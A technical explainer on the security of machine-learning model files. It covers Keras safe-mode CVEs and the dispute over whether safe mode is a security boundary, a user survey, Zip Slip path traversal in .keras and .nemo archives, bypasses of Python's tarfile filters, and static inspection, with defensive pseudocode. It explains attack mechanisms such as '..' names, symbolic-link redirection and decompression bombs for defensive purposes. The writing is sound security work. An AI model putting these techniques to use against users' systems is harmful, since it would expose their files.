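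Two more safe mode flaws became public in 2026, both in layers that load another model format. `TFSMLayer` wraps a model in TensorFlow's SavedModel format, which can contain harmful operations. In CVE-2026-1462, a `.keras` file could point to an external SavedModel, and Keras would load it despite `safe_mode=True`. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), the code runs at inference, when the user gives the model data, so loading could appear to succeed.

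According to Keras's release notes, reposted as NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2* and *pypi keras 3.12.1*, rebuilding a `TFSMLayer` now raises an error unless the user has explicitly turned safe mode off. The published description names only version 3.13.0 as vulnerable, but the check first appeared in 3.12.1 and 3.13.2, so users of earlier Keras 3 releases should assume they don't have it.

In CVE-2026-12484, `TorchModuleWrapper.from_config` unpickles the wrapped PyTorch module when a program calls the method directly and safe mode has not been set. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3634* lists 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 as fixed versions, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026) lists 3.15.0 as vulnerable. Until this conflict is resolved, programs should not call the method on an untrusted configuration under any version.

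### What an installed version leaves open

The command `python -m pip show keras` shows the installed version without loading any model. The table lists the ways code can still execute when safe mode is on. "None listed" means the advisories discussed here describe no such flaw for that version.

| Installed Keras | `.keras` file through `load_model` | `.h5` file through `load_model` | Lambda layer rebuilt outside `load_model` |
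|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.13 | No safe mode, so stored lambdas run | Stored lambdas run | Open |
| 2.13 to 2.15 | Stored lambdas refused, but no allowlist of modules | Stored lambdas run | Open |
| 3.0.0 to 3.8.0 | CVE-2025-1550, CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906, CVE-2026-1462 | Stored lambdas run | Open |
| 3.9.0 to 3.10.0 | CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906, CVE-2026-1462 | Stored lambdas run | Open |
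| 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 | CVE-2025-49655, CVE-2026-1462 | Stored lambdas run | Open |
| 3.11.3 to 3.12.0 | CVE-2026-1462 | Stored lambdas refused | Open |
| 3.12.1 to 3.12.2 | None listed | Stored lambdas refused | Open |
| 3.12.3 | None listed | Stored lambdas refused | Closed |
| 3.13.0 to 3.13.1 | CVE-2026-1462 | Stored lambdas refused | Open |
| 3.13.2 to 3.14.1 | None listed | Stored lambdas refused | Open |
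| 3.15.0 | None listed | Stored lambdas refused | Closed |

A higher Keras version number does not always mean a safer release. Version 3.12.3 has fixes that 3.13.0 lacks, because the developers maintained the 3.12 series alongside the newer ones.

The first two rows still describe many installations. Digregorio and colleagues counted downloads from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, between 5 and 26 March 2025, the three weeks after 3.9.0 came out. Version 3.9.0 had the most downloads, followed by 2.15.0 with 1.1 million and 2.13.1 with 900,000, both released in 2023. No other Keras 3 release reached 500,000. Automated systems account for some of these downloads, so the counts don't show how many people use each version, but they do suggest that many projects stay on old versions long after a security fix.

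Safe mode also leaves out whole classes of problem. *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package*, a list kept by the software development platform GitLab, has eleven entries for 2026, and only three concern safe mode. The others involve reading weights, path traversal and exhausted memory. According to one entry, safe mode covers the rebuilding of objects but not the reading of weights.

Weights can be a security risk because an HDF5 file may contain a link that makes the library load an array from another file on the same machine. A malicious model could use this to load part of a private file as if it were weights. The attacker would then need to see the result, for example because the user saved the model again and shared it, or offered its predictions to the public. Keras has tightened its checks more than once. Versions 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 forbid external links and virtual datasets (arrays assembled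 from other files) and apply the same rules to older `.h5` files, according to the release notes reposted as NewReleases' *github keras-team/keras v3.12.2* and *pypi Keras 3.14.1*.

A layer's ordinary settings can cause a similar leak. `StringLookup` turns words into numbers using a vocabulary, and the model's author can supply that vocabulary as a file location. GitLab's list for 2025 includes a flaw that let a crafted `.keras` file use this setting to make Keras read a local file or contact a network address, even with safe mode on.

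A model file can also exhaust a program's memory. An HDF5 file of a few hundred kilobytes can declare an array with 50 million rows and 50 million columns while storing almost none of it, and a program that tries to reserve space for the whole array will crash. Keras first fixed this in its file editor, a separate tool for examining and changing saved models, and `load_model` turned out to have the same weakness. GitLab lists versions before 3.15.0 as affected, but *CVE-2026-12570* in Debian's security tracker also includes 3.15.0. A crash matters more on a server that loads models for many users than on a laptop.

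Even a complete list of CVEs would miss some flaws. Digregorio and colleagues found that in January 2025 the Keras developers stopped the loader from reading pickles inside `.npz` files, a rarely used alternative to HDF5 for storing weights, without issuing a CVE or an advisory. Someone had reported the problem in February 2024 to huntr, which appears to have rejected the report.

### Whether safe mode is a security boundary

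Google and the Keras maintainers have taken different positions on whether safe mode is a security boundary, a line that attackers should not be able to cross. Developers treat any way across such a boundary as a vulnerability.

The disagreement arose over the `.h5` flaw, which Digregorio and colleagues reported to Google's open-source security team. The team, which handles reports for projects connected with Google, closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It then told the researchers it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, because the feature wasn't reliable enough. Its review panel had changed its mind while handling the earlier report on the reuse of Keras's own functions. The team conceded that "safe mode" might be a poor name. It also said it did not speak for the Keras developers and referred the researchers to them.

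In version 3.11.3, the Keras developers fixed the flaw. They later added checks for `TFSMLayer` and for the unset flag, and their release notes list the `TFSMLayer` change as a security fix. Google still issued the CVE number for the `.h5` flaw, in its separate role as a CVE-assigning authority.

The case for Google's position starts with the fact that Keras has to run code to rebuild a model. It imports classes, creates objects with settings from the file, and runs their code to connect them. Google's team told the researchers that models are code and that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible". The history of safe mode gives this view some support. The allowlist in Keras 3.9 was bypassed within days, and the release that closed the bypass introduced a new flaw. Every layer that opens a file or another model format is another place where a developer can forget the check.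 Telling users that safe mode is a security boundary might also persuade them to load a stranger's model on a machine that holds their passwords.

Not fixing such flaws would have drawbacks too. It may be fair to call making Python loading safe in general "infeasible", but that doesn't describe the `.h5` flaw, which arose because Keras failed to pass an argument from one function to another. Fixing it made attacks harder. The CERT Coordination Center published its Lambda warning because newcomers may simply trust the library, and that reason applies here as well.

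The maintainers' reasons must be inferred mostly from their releases. Safe mode is on by default, so it protects people who have never heard of it. It stops the simplest attack, a malicious lambda, which researchers have found in real models on Hugging Face. The fixes have added new kinds of restrictions. Keras began by refusing one marker, then limited the modules, then limited the types of object, and now refuses a stored lambda when nobody has stated a preference. Each step blocks a group of attacks, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

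Much of the dispute is about who is responsible for a bypass. If safe mode is a security boundary, Keras is at fault and users can expect a fix. If it isn't, a user who loaded an untrusted model on an ordinary machine took the risk knowingly, at least in theory. It is reasonable for the Keras developers to keep fixing safe mode and for Google to decline to guarantee it.

Anyone who receives a model file is safer acting on Google's view, and the maintainers' work is a reason to upgrade. Safe mode should stay on, and a file from a stranger should still be opened in an isolated environment. Corgea describes CVE-2026-12481 as breaking a boundary that Keras tells its users to trust, but still advises treating third-party models as executable content. JFrog considers patches for individual flaws insufficient and recommends sandboxing and scanning.

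### How the name affects users

Digregorio and colleagues tested Google's worry about misplaced trust with a survey. They recruited participants through social media and by contacting professionals in universities and industry, without mentioning that the study was about security, to avoid priming them. Of the 62 people who completed the survey, the analysis covers only the 53 who had loaded or shared machine-learning models. Of these, 33 gave machine learning or AI as their main field, 9 gave cybersecurity, and 11 worked in related areas such as data science and robotics. On average, they rated their own expertise in machine learning at 3.47 out of 5.

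The survey had 14 multiple-choice questions, six of which allowed comments. Its central part showed four short scripts that loaded a shared model. Two used Keras and differed only in whether safe mode was on. The other two used PyTorch and differed in the `weights_only` option. Participants rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort. They could choose from a list that included ethical concerns, biased data and security risks, or write their own.

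| Script | Mean comfort, out of 10 | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

With safe mode on, four of the nine cybersecurity specialists were still worried, compared with four of the 44 participants from other fields.

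Each person rated both versions, so the researchers compared the two ratings person by person with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test estimates how likely such a consistent shift would be if the option made no difference. For Keras, the probability was about three in a billion and the effect size was 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. For PyTorch, the probability was about five in a thousand and the effect size was 0.42.

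With their protective options off, the Keras and PyTorch scripts both allow a malicious model to run any code, yet 44 participants worried about this for Keras and only 28 for PyTorch. People seem to notice the danger more readily when they read `safe_mode=False` than when they read `weights_only=False`. They may also feel too safe when they read `safe_mode=True`. Digregorio and colleagues offer another explanation for why concern changed less between the two settings with PyTorch. They had told participants that the restricted option requires a separate model definition, possibly from shared code, and people may have counted that as a risk of its own.

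The researchers describe their findings as indicative, because 53 people are too few to represent everyone who works with models. Recruitment adds to the uncertainty, since it reached people who followed certain accounts or knew certain colleagues. The statistical test shows that the shift was unlikely to be chance, but only within this group.

Showing two nearly identical scripts in the same survey may also have drawn attention to the one word that differed. In everyday work, people see a single call to `load_model`, often without the option written out. The survey also didn't test the same option under another name, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from the word "safe" and how much from knowing that the option blocks something.

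Participants had reason to feel somewhat more comfortable, because safe mode blocks stored lambdas. Their sharp drop in concern about code execution is harder to justify, because researchers have found flaws in safe mode. The ratings don't measure what participants do with real files, though, and someone who is comfortable with a script might still run it in a sandbox.

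## Unpacking a model archive without writing outside its directory

Safe mode controls what Keras builds from a model's configuration. It has no effect on where an unpacking program puts the files inside an archive, so a model with a harmless configuration may still let an attacker overwrite a file on the user's machine. To prevent this, the program has to work out where each entry will go and check that the location is inside the target directory before writing anything.

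### How an entry's name becomes a path

The unpacker joins each entry's name, such as `assets/vocab.txt`, to the target directory, and the operating system works out which file the joined path refers to. In a path, `..` means the directory above. Suppose the target is `/srv/models/m1` and the archive has an entry called `../../other/notes.txt`:

```
joined path          /srv/models/m1/../../other/notes.txt
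after the first ..   /srv/models/../other/notes.txt
after the second ..  /srv/other/notes.txt
```

The first `..` cancels `m1` and the second cancels `models`, so the file ends up in `/srv/other`. If that directory already has a `notes.txt` that the user has permission to change, most unpackers replace it.

A name containing `..` can be harmless. For example, `assets/../config.json` resolves to `config.json` inside the target directory. A reliable check therefore tests the resolved path as well as the name.

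An absolute name starts from the top of the file system and needs no `..` at all. Python's usual function for joining paths discards the target when the second part is absolute:

```
os.path.join("/srv/models/m1", "/srv/other/notes.txt")
    gives "/srv/other/notes.txt"
```

On Windows, an absolute name may start with a drive letter such as `C:`, and a backslash separates directories. Palo Alto Networks' guide *Understanding Model Threats* also lists `~` (the user's home directory) and `$` (the start of an environment variable) as suspicious patterns. Those two matter only if the program expands them before writing.

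Links are harder to spot. A symbolic link is a file-system entry that points to another path, and the operating system follows it when a program opens it. A TAR archive can store links alongside ordinary files:

```
entry 1   assets              symbolic link to /srv/other
entry 2   assets/notes.txt    ordinary file
```

An archive can contain a symbolic link named `assets` that points to `/srv/other`, followed by a file named `assets/notes.txt`. Neither name contains `..` or begins with a slash, but once the unpacker has created the link, writing `assets/notes.txt` puts the file in `/srv/other`. According to huntr, even loaders that strip `../` from names often fail to block links. A hard link is also unsafe because it is a second name for an existing file, and writing to it changes the original.

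### Zip Slip and Python's two archive modules

Path traversal was already a known problem when Snyk named it Zip Slip, as the company acknowledged in *Public Disclosure of a Critical Arbitrary File Overwrite Vulnerability* (2018). Snyk had found the flaw in thousands of projects, including some from HP, Amazon and Apache. Java projects were the worst affected. Snyk's *Zip Slip Vulnerability* attributes this to the lack of a central Java library for high-level work with archives, so many programmers wrote or copied their own unpacking code.

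The name "Zip Slip" is slightly misleading, because the flaw also affects TAR, RAR, 7z and other formats. Python's TAR module had a CVE for it, CVE-2007-4559, long before Snyk's campaign, and in Python, TAR has been much more dangerous than ZIP.

The `extract` and `extractall` methods of Python's `zipfile` module remove leading slashes, drive letters and any `..` components from entry names without warning, so the entry `../../other/notes.txt` would go to `/srv/models/m1/other/notes.txt`. They also ignore the field in which a ZIP archive records file permissions, according to Python's packaging standard. The same field marks an entry as a symbolic link, so `zipfile` writes a link as an ordinary text file containing the link's target path.

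This protection covers only those two methods. A program that reads an entry's contents with `zipfile` and builds the destination path itself is not protected.

The `tarfile` module used to honour nearly everything in an archive, including absolute names, `..`, links and device files, which makes sense for restoring a backup of one's own computer. Python's manual warned users never to extract untrusted archives without inspecting them first, but Petr Viktorin, a Python developer, thought the warning inadequate. In *PEP 706*, his design document for changing the module, Viktorin (2023) points out that the manual didn't explain what to inspect, and that the inspection is difficult. Someone checking the entries in advance would have to track how each one would change the disk, because a link extracted early can redirect a file extracted later.

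Viktorin's solution was the extraction filter, a function that Python calls just before it extracts each entry. The filter can examine the disk as it is at that moment, and then accept, modify or refuse the entry. Python provides three:

| Entry in the archive | `fully_trusted` | `tar` | `data` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name with a leading slash | Uses the name as given | Strips the slash | Strips the slash |
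| Name that resolves outside the target | Writes the file | Refuses | Refuses |
| Link that points outside the target | Creates the link | Creates the link | Refuses |
| Device file or pipe | Creates it | Creates it | Refuses |
| Owner and group | Tries to apply them | Tries to apply them | Ignores them |

A model archive is plain data, so `data` is the right choice:

```
with tarfile.open("model.nemo") as archive:
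    archive.extractall(new_directory, filter="data")
```

Python 3.12 introduced the filters, but when a program doesn't choose one, 3.12 and 3.13 still use `fully_trusted` and only print a warning. Python 3.14 was the first version to use `data` by default. The developers also added the filters to older series, including 3.11 in April 2023, according to Viktorin's *[3.11] gh-102950* (2023), and 3.9 from release 3.9.17, according to Python's *[3.9] gh-102950*. The default in those series did not change.

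If Python is too old to have filters, the call above raises an error, which is much safer than extracting without protection. Programs can also set a default filter for all their archives. Viktorin made that setting accept only a function, not a name such as `'data'`, because an older Python would have silently ignored the name, just as Keras ignored `safe_mode` for `.h5` files.

He also rejected an earlier proposal for a separate class called `SafeTarFile`. His reasons were that the name would mislead people, since no general archive tool can rule out every unwanted effect, and that anyone who didn't know about the class would still use the unsafe default.

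### Whether a .keras file can escape its directory

Both huntr and JFrog list `.keras` files among the model archives exposed to Zip Slip. In *Zip-based model attempting ZipSlip path traversal*, JFrog reasons that these files are ZIP archives and that the model library "may extract some or all of the files" in them. The page demonstrates the attack only in a different library, MLeap.

For `load_model`, the claim doesn't hold up. In the source code of the 2025 releases of Keras 3, the function opens a `.keras` file with `zipfile` and handles the entries as follows:

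- It reads `config.json` directly from the archive, without writing it to disk.
- It looks for the weights under the fixed name `model.weights.h5`. If there is enough memory it reads them straight in, and otherwise it extracts that one entry to a temporary directory.
- If the archive has more than the usual three entries, Keras assumes that some layers saved extra files, called assets, such as a vocabulary. It then extracts the whole archive to a temporary directory.

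An attacker could trigger the full extraction by adding a fourth entry. But Keras extracts the files with `zipfile`'s `extractall`, so an entry named `../../other/notes.txt` would become `other/notes.txt` inside the temporary directory, which Keras deletes afterwards. A symbolic link would become a text file. None of the Keras advisories discussed here describes a `.keras` file writing outside its directory through `load_model`.

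Unpacking a `.keras` file outside Keras still carries some risk. Someone who does it manually depends on the tool they use, and a server written in Java or Go has its own unpacking code. An oversized asset could also fill the disk. JFrog's advice to check every ZIP-based model is therefore sensible, even though Keras itself is not a good example of the flaw.

### Two flaws in Keras's download function

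Keras has had path traversal problems in its download function, `keras.utils.get_file`. With `extract=True`, this function also unpacks the ZIP or TAR archive it downloads.

Before extracting a TAR archive, Keras used its own function, `filter_safe_paths`, instead of Python's `data` filter to drop entries that seemed to lead outside the target directory. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1486* (2026) reproduces the original advisory, GHSA-hjqc-jx6g-rwp9, which explains how an archive could get past this check. Because operating systems limit the length of a path, Python's resolver would stop following links if an archive contained a long enough chain of them, and would treat the rest of the path as literal text. The file then ended up at a different path from the one that had passed the check.

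Keras 3.12.0 fixed the flaw by adding `filter="data"` to the call. All earlier versions are affected, including Keras 2.

The fix also depends on Python, because the same trick worked against the `data` filter itself until June 2025 (CVE-2025-4517), so upgrading Keras isn't enough if the Python installation still has the faulty filter. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-12060* warns against upgrading only Python, since older Keras versions never enable the filter.

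This flaw has two CVE numbers. Google published CVE-2025-12060 on 30 October 2025, and NVD's *CVE-2025-12060* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, links to the advisory GHSA-hjqc-jx6g-rwp9. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-12638* (2025) shows that huntr published CVE-2025-12638 four weeks later. The reporter had also sent the flaw to huntr and, according to the advisory, received no response, which may explain the duplication. GitLab's *CVE-2025-12638* (2025) records that the second advisory has been withdrawn as a duplicate of the first. CVE-2025-12060 is therefore the number to use, though a tool that checks for outdated packages may report both.

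The second flaw, which Rapid7 lists as CVE-2026-11816, was a comparison with the wrong directory. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2324* (2026) explains that Keras resolved each entry's name against the program's current working directory instead of the directory it was extracting to. Here is what that check does with the entry from the first example, when the real target is `/srv/models/m1`:

| Working directory | Path that Keras checked | Result |
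|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/work` | `/home/other/notes.txt` | Outside the working directory, so Keras refuses it |
| `/` | `/other/notes.txt` | Inside the working directory, so Keras accepts it |

In the second case, the file would go to `/srv/other/notes.txt` unless another check stopped it. Programs in containers, automated build systems and hosted notebooks often run in `/`, where the check could never refuse anything because every path on the machine is inside `/`. Elsewhere the check was usually right by luck, because a name with enough `..` components to leave one directory will generally leave another.

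The flaw matters most for TAR archives, since `zipfile` cleans the names in ZIP archives. With ZIP archives, the main effect was that Keras crashed on reaching a blocked entry, leaving the archive partly extracted. For TAR archives, the `data` filter, which Keras began using in 3.12.0, provides a second check. Python's developers added this filter to the 3.11 series in 2023, although according to OSV, Python 3.11 lacks it. The missing protection is probably due to Keras, which may use the filter only on Python 3.12 and later.

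Keras 3.14.0 fixed the working-directory check. OSV lists 3.12.3 and 3.13.2 as affected, so a user who chose 3.12.3 for its safe mode fixes still has this flaw.

### MLeap and NeMo archives

MLeap, a library for running trained models in Java programs, had a Zip Slip flaw. *CVE-2023-5245*, in the research database of the security company Averlon, describes how the method `FileUtil.extract()` wrote out every entry in a ZIP archive without checking whether its path stayed inside the target directory. MLeap called this method when it created a TensorFlow model from a file in the SavedModel format. Averlon doesn't name a fixed version, so anyone who needs MLeap should confirm that their release compares each entry's resolved path with the target directory.

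`.nemo` files need particular care because they are TAR archives, so `zipfile`'s cleaning of names doesn't apply. Palo Alto Networks singles out NeMo as a framework whose archives are exposed to this attack. The risk depends on the code that unpacks the file and on the Python version. In Python 3.13 or earlier, `extractall` accepts every name and link in the archive unless the program asks for a filter.

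Palo Alto Networks advises removing the malicious entry if possible and rejecting the archive otherwise. It is better to always reject the archive, because an entry that uses `..` to leave its directory is unlikely to be an accident, and whoever added it could also have altered the pickle inside the `.ckpt` file.

### Bypasses of Python's data filter

Python's filters have had security flaws. Seth Larson announced several on 3 June 2025 in *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module*. The most serious, CVE-2025-4517, allowed a crafted archive to write files anywhere the user could, even when the program used the `data` filter. OSV's *CVE-2025-4517* (2025) scores it at 9.4 out of 10.

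The Mail Archive's copy of the announcement describes three related flaws, and Python's monthly list of notices, *Security-announce* (2026), adds three more from June 2026. Another followed in August, which Coopersmith (*CPython*, 2026) forwarded to a public security mailing list.

| Flaw | Announced | What a crafted archive could do despite the filter |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-4517 | June 2025 | Write files outside the target |
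| CVE-2025-4330 | June 2025 | Create links that point outside the target |
| CVE-2025-4138 | June 2025 | Create symbolic links outside the target |
| CVE-2024-12718 | June 2025 | Change the metadata of some files, such as their modification time |
| CVE-2026-7774 | June 2026 | Write files outside the target, using links with empty or directory-like names |
| CVE-2026-11940 | June 2026 | Create a symbolic link that points outside the target |
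| CVE-2026-4360 | June 2026 | Set an unexpected owner on a file, if the program calls `extract` |
| CVE-2026-19672 | August 2026 | Create empty directories outside the target |

CVE-2026-11940 shows why links are so hard to check. The target of a symbolic link can be a relative path, which the operating system reads from the directory containing the link. Moving the link therefore changes where it points. When an archive contained a hard link to a symbolic link, Python could check the symbolic link in its original place and then recreate it in the hard link's place:

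```
link checked in      /srv/models/m1/a/b    ../../notes.txt  means  /srv/models/m1/notes.txt
link recreated in    /srv/models/m1        ../../notes.txt  means  /srv/notes.txt
```

This was an incomplete fix of CVE-2025-4330 from the year before.

CVE-2026-19672 involved an entry name that led out of the target directory and back in, such as `../spare/../m1/notes.txt`, and didn't require links. The name resolves to a path inside `/srv/models/m1`, so the filter correctly accepted it. But Python then created the intermediate directories from the name as written, which produced an empty `/srv/models/spare`. The attacker had to know that the target was called `m1`, so extracting to a directory with a random name prevents the attack. Windows was not affected.

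In June 2025, Larson offered a short check that refused links containing `..`, for people who couldn't upgrade immediately, then replaced it with a corrected version. One published version skipped every entry that wasn't a hard link, so it never checked symbolic links. Viktorin had warned that hand-written checks of this kind are easy to get wrong.

Python (2025) lists the releases that fixed the first four flaws, and OSV's *CVE-2026-11940* (2026) gives those for the hard-link flaw:

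| Python series | Default filter for TAR | June 2025 flaws fixed in | CVE-2026-11940 fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | `fully_trusted` | 3.9.23 | No fix listed |
| 3.10 | `fully_trusted` | 3.10.18 | 3.10.21 |
| 3.11 | `fully_trusted` | 3.11.13 | 3.11.16 |
| 3.12 | `fully_trusted` | 3.12.11 | 3.12.14 |
| 3.13 | `fully_trusted` | 3.13.4 | 3.13.15 |
| 3.14 | `data` | Before 3.14.0 | 3.14.7 |

The versions in the table are minimums. The August flaw became public after CVE-2026-11940, so users should install the newest release in their series.

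### A safe extraction check

Apart from CVE-2026-19672, all the bypasses in the first table above relied on links. A model archive has no obvious need for links, since it only has to hold some files and perhaps a few directories. An unpacker for model files can therefore refuse links altogether, which is much simpler than deciding which ones are safe. Here is a check for ZIP and TAR archives in pseudocode, where "refuse" means stop, delete the new directory and report the archive:

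```
root = resolve(a new, empty directory with a random name)
entries = 0
total = 0
seen = empty set

for each entry in the archive:
    entries = entries + 1
    if entries > MAX_ENTRIES: refuse
    if entry is not a regular file or a directory: refuse

    destination = resolve(join(root, entry.name))
    if destination does not begin with all of root's components: refuse
    if lowercase(destination) is in seen: refuse
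    add lowercase(destination) to seen

    if entry is a directory:
        create destination
    else:
        create the parent directories of destination
        for each block of data in entry:
            total = total + length(block)
            if total > MAX_BYTES: refuse
            write block to destination
```

The check resolves both paths because the target's own path may contain a link. On macOS, for example, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`. If the program resolved only the destination for a target in `/tmp`, the two paths would never match and the program would refuse every entry. The program also uses the resolved destination to create directories, which avoids the mistake in CVE-2026-19672.

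The comparison has to work on whole path components. Many programmers instead test whether the destination, as a string, starts with the target. Suppose the target is `/srv/models/m1` again, another model is in `/srv/models/m10`, and the archive has an entry called `../m10/notes.txt`:

| Test | Target | Destination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| String prefix | `/srv/models/m1` | `/srv/models/m10/notes.txt` | Accepts, because the first 14 characters match |
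| Components | `srv`, `models`, `m1` | `srv`, `models`, `m10`, `notes.txt` | Refuses, because `m1` and `m10` differ |

The string test would let the archive overwrite the other model's files. Snyk's *zip slip cheat sheet* prevents this by adding a separator to the end of the target before comparing, so the destination has to start with `/srv/models/m1/`. In Python, the `is_relative_to` method of path objects compares paths component by component, but it doesn't resolve `..` or links, so the program has to call `resolve` on both paths first.

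Searching the names for suspicious text is weaker. JFrog's page includes a short script that flags any name that starts with `..` or contains `../`. It would catch the first example in this section, but it would miss absolute names, Windows backslashes in the middle of a name, and symbolic links, which the same page describes as a second way to carry out the attack. It would also flag every file in a harmless directory called `old..`, because the file's name would contain `../`.

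The limits on size and number protect against archives meant to fill the disk, which Python's filters don't attempt to stop. The program counts the bytes it writes because the size recorded in the archive may be false. Trained weights usually compress poorly, so a limit of a few times the size of the model file should be enough for most models. Operating-system limits on disk space, memory and processor time are a useful backup.

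The `seen` set catches repeated names. A TAR archive may contain several versions of the same file, and later ones normally overwrite earlier ones, so someone might inspect a harmless `config.yaml` and then load a different one. Converting names to lowercase also catches pairs such as `Config.yaml` and `config.yaml`, which are the same file on most Windows and macOS systems.

For TAR archives, Python programmers can combine the ban on links with the `data` filter:

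```
def model_filter(member, path):
    if not (member.isreg() or member.isdir()):
        raise tarfile.SpecialFileError(member)
    return tarfile.data_filter(member, path)

archive.extractall(new_directory, filter=model_filter)
```

This filter rejects everything except regular files and directories, then applies Python's own rules to what is left. It doesn't count entries or bytes, so the program has to limit both. The manual page for Python's *tarfile* module recommends `extractall` over `extract`, because `extract` leaves several problems to the programmer. The manual also warns that an extraction stopped by an error may leave files behind, so the program should delete the new directory if the filter rejects anything.

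Someone who knows the format can also use an allowlist of file names. For a `.keras` file, the list contains the usual three entries and sometimes an `assets` directory. The contents of a `.nemo` file vary more, so its list has to be looser. Neither list should include a shell script or a file called `authorized_keys`, even if its path stays inside the target directory.

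## Inspecting a model file without unpacking or loading it

Static inspection means reading a file's structure and contents without unpacking it to disk, loading it or running anything in it. For example, reading an archive's list of entries reveals a bad name without writing anything to disk. A careful unpacker rejects a bad entry only when it reaches it, and by then it may have written several others.

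### Why loading and unpacking are poor ways to look

Loading a Keras model to print a summary of its layers usually runs the functions stored in it. Unpacking the archive and reading `config.json` in a text editor does not run them, but the unpacker may write files under names that the sender chose. Both methods therefore give the sender a chance to do harm before the recipient has learned anything about the file.

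A model file can be inspected without unpacking or loading it, because the names and instructions an attacker needs to run code take up very little space. They sit in the archive's index, in `config.json` or in a pickle's opcodes, and the rest of the file is nearly all weights. Larson (2025), in *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits*, a paper on archive security for the Python Software Foundation, notes that a program can get most of what it needs from an archive without decompressing all of it. According to Python's `zipfile` documentation, users should never extract an untrusted archive without inspecting it first, and JFrog says the same about loading any ZIP-based model.

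An inspector that rejects every link can check each entry's name separately. Viktorin argues against inspecting in advance because a link can redirect a later entry, but that argument doesn't apply here.

A tool described as an inspector may still rebuild the model. The `inspect_file` function in a draft Keras file inspector posted on GitHub reads `config.json` straight from the archive. If the user supplies no reference model for comparison, it then passes the configuration to `deserialize_keras_object`, which rebuilds the model. Before using an inspection tool on a stranger's file, it is worth checking whether it imports Keras or PyTorch and what it calls.

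### Identifying the format

The sender chooses the extension, so the inspector should look at the bytes. Most of the relevant formats begin with a fixed signature, written here in hexadecimal:

| Format | Signature | Position |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP (`.keras`, recent `.pt`) | `50 4B 03 04`, which starts with the letters "PK" | Start of the file |
| HDF5 (`.h5`) | `89 48 44 46 0D 0A 1A 0A` | Start of the file |
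| TAR (`.nemo`) | `75 73 74 61 72`, the letters "ustar" | Byte 257 |
| gzip (a compressed TAR, for example) | `1F 8B` | Start of the file |
| Pickle, protocol 2 or later | `80`, then the protocol number | Start of the file |

The oldest pickles have no signature, so the inspector can't assume that an unrecognised file is harmless data.

Existing scanners seem to handle renamed files well. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, gave malicious pickles from five families misleading extensions such as `.txt` and `.py`, or no extension. They ran three scanners on the files, and the verdict stayed the same in all 15 comparisons. The test changed only the file names, not the bytes.

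An inspector should check the end of a ZIP archive as well as the start. ZIP readers find the index from the end of the file, so an archive still works with other data in front of it. Larson describes how programmers use this to attach an archive to a program, producing one file that can be read as either. This is useful for self-extracting archives, but there is no reason for a `.keras` file to also be valid in another format.

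### Reading the index

Three lines of Python list a ZIP archive's entries:

```
with zipfile.ZipFile("model.keras") as archive:
    for entry in archive.infolist():
        print(entry.filename, entry.compress_size, entry.file_size)
```

Opening the ZIP archive reads only its index. The TAR equivalent is to open the file with `tarfile.open("model.nemo", "r:")` and loop over its members. TAR has no index, so Python reads each entry's header and skips the data in between.

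The inspector then looks for several things:

- Names that lead outside the target directory. The path check for unpacking works here too, with an imaginary target and no disk access. The inspector can afford to be stricter than an unpacker and flag every `..`, backslash, drive letter and leading slash, because the libraries that save models have no reason to write them.
- Links, device files and anything else that isn't a regular file or directory. For a ZIP entry, `zipfile` stores the field that marks links in `external_attr`. Python's `zipfile.Path` has had an `is_symlink` method since 3.12, but according to the Python documentation it always returned false until 3.13.
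- Repeated names, ignoring upper and lower case.
- Encrypted entries, which the inspector can't read, and unusual compression. Python can now read five ZIP compression methods, but older releases and some other tools lack the newer ones. An inspector for model files can accept plain storage and deflate, the usual method, and flag the rest.
- Implausible sizes. Larson describes archives of 10 MB that expand to hundreds of terabytes, because the index refers to the same compressed data many times. PyPI refuses packages that expand more than 50 times. ModelAudit, an open-source model scanner, flags ZIP archives above 100 times, according to Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*.

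Since the recorded sizes may be false, the inspector has to limit what it reads as well as checking what the index declares.

Some archives contain other archives. For example, a `.nemo` file contains a `.ckpt` file, which is usually a PyTorch ZIP with a pickle inside. Python's `extractfile` method for TAR archives returns a readable object without writing to disk, so the inspector can open the inner archive the same way and repeat the checks. Promptfoo describes a configurable limit on this nesting, without which a scanner could spend a very long time on one archive.

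### Searching the whole configuration

The inspector reads `config.json` into memory with a limit:

```
LIMIT = 20_000_000
with archive.open("config.json") as f:
    text = f.read(LIMIT + 1)
if len(text) > LIMIT:
    report("config.json is too large")
else:
    config = json.loads(text)
```

The 20 MB limit is generous for a description of layers. A limit is needed because JSON can do harm without containing any code. The Python documentation for *json* warns that a malicious JSON text can use up a great deal of processor time and memory, and recommends limiting its size.

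Next the inspector has to check every part of the configuration. Zhao and colleagues' MalHug system reads a model's configuration without loading the model, but the algorithm in their paper checks only the top-level list of layers. A Keras model can contain another model as a layer, or a wrapper layer that applies another layer repeatedly, and the algorithm would miss the layers inside both. huntr's *Hunting Vulnerabilities in Keras Model Deserialization* points out that the training settings also name modules and classes, for example for the optimizer.

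The remedy is to ignore what the configuration is supposed to look like and visit every nested table in it:

```
def walk(config):
    stack = [("top", config)]
    while stack:
        place, value = stack.pop()
        if isinstance(value, dict):
            yield place, value
            for key, item in value.items():
                stack.append((f"{place}.{key}", item))
        elif isinstance(value, list):
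            for i, item in enumerate(value):
                stack.append((f"{place}[{i}]", item))
```

This function keeps a list of items to visit instead of calling itself, so deep nesting can't exhaust Python's call stack. `place` records where the function found each table, which a person will need later.

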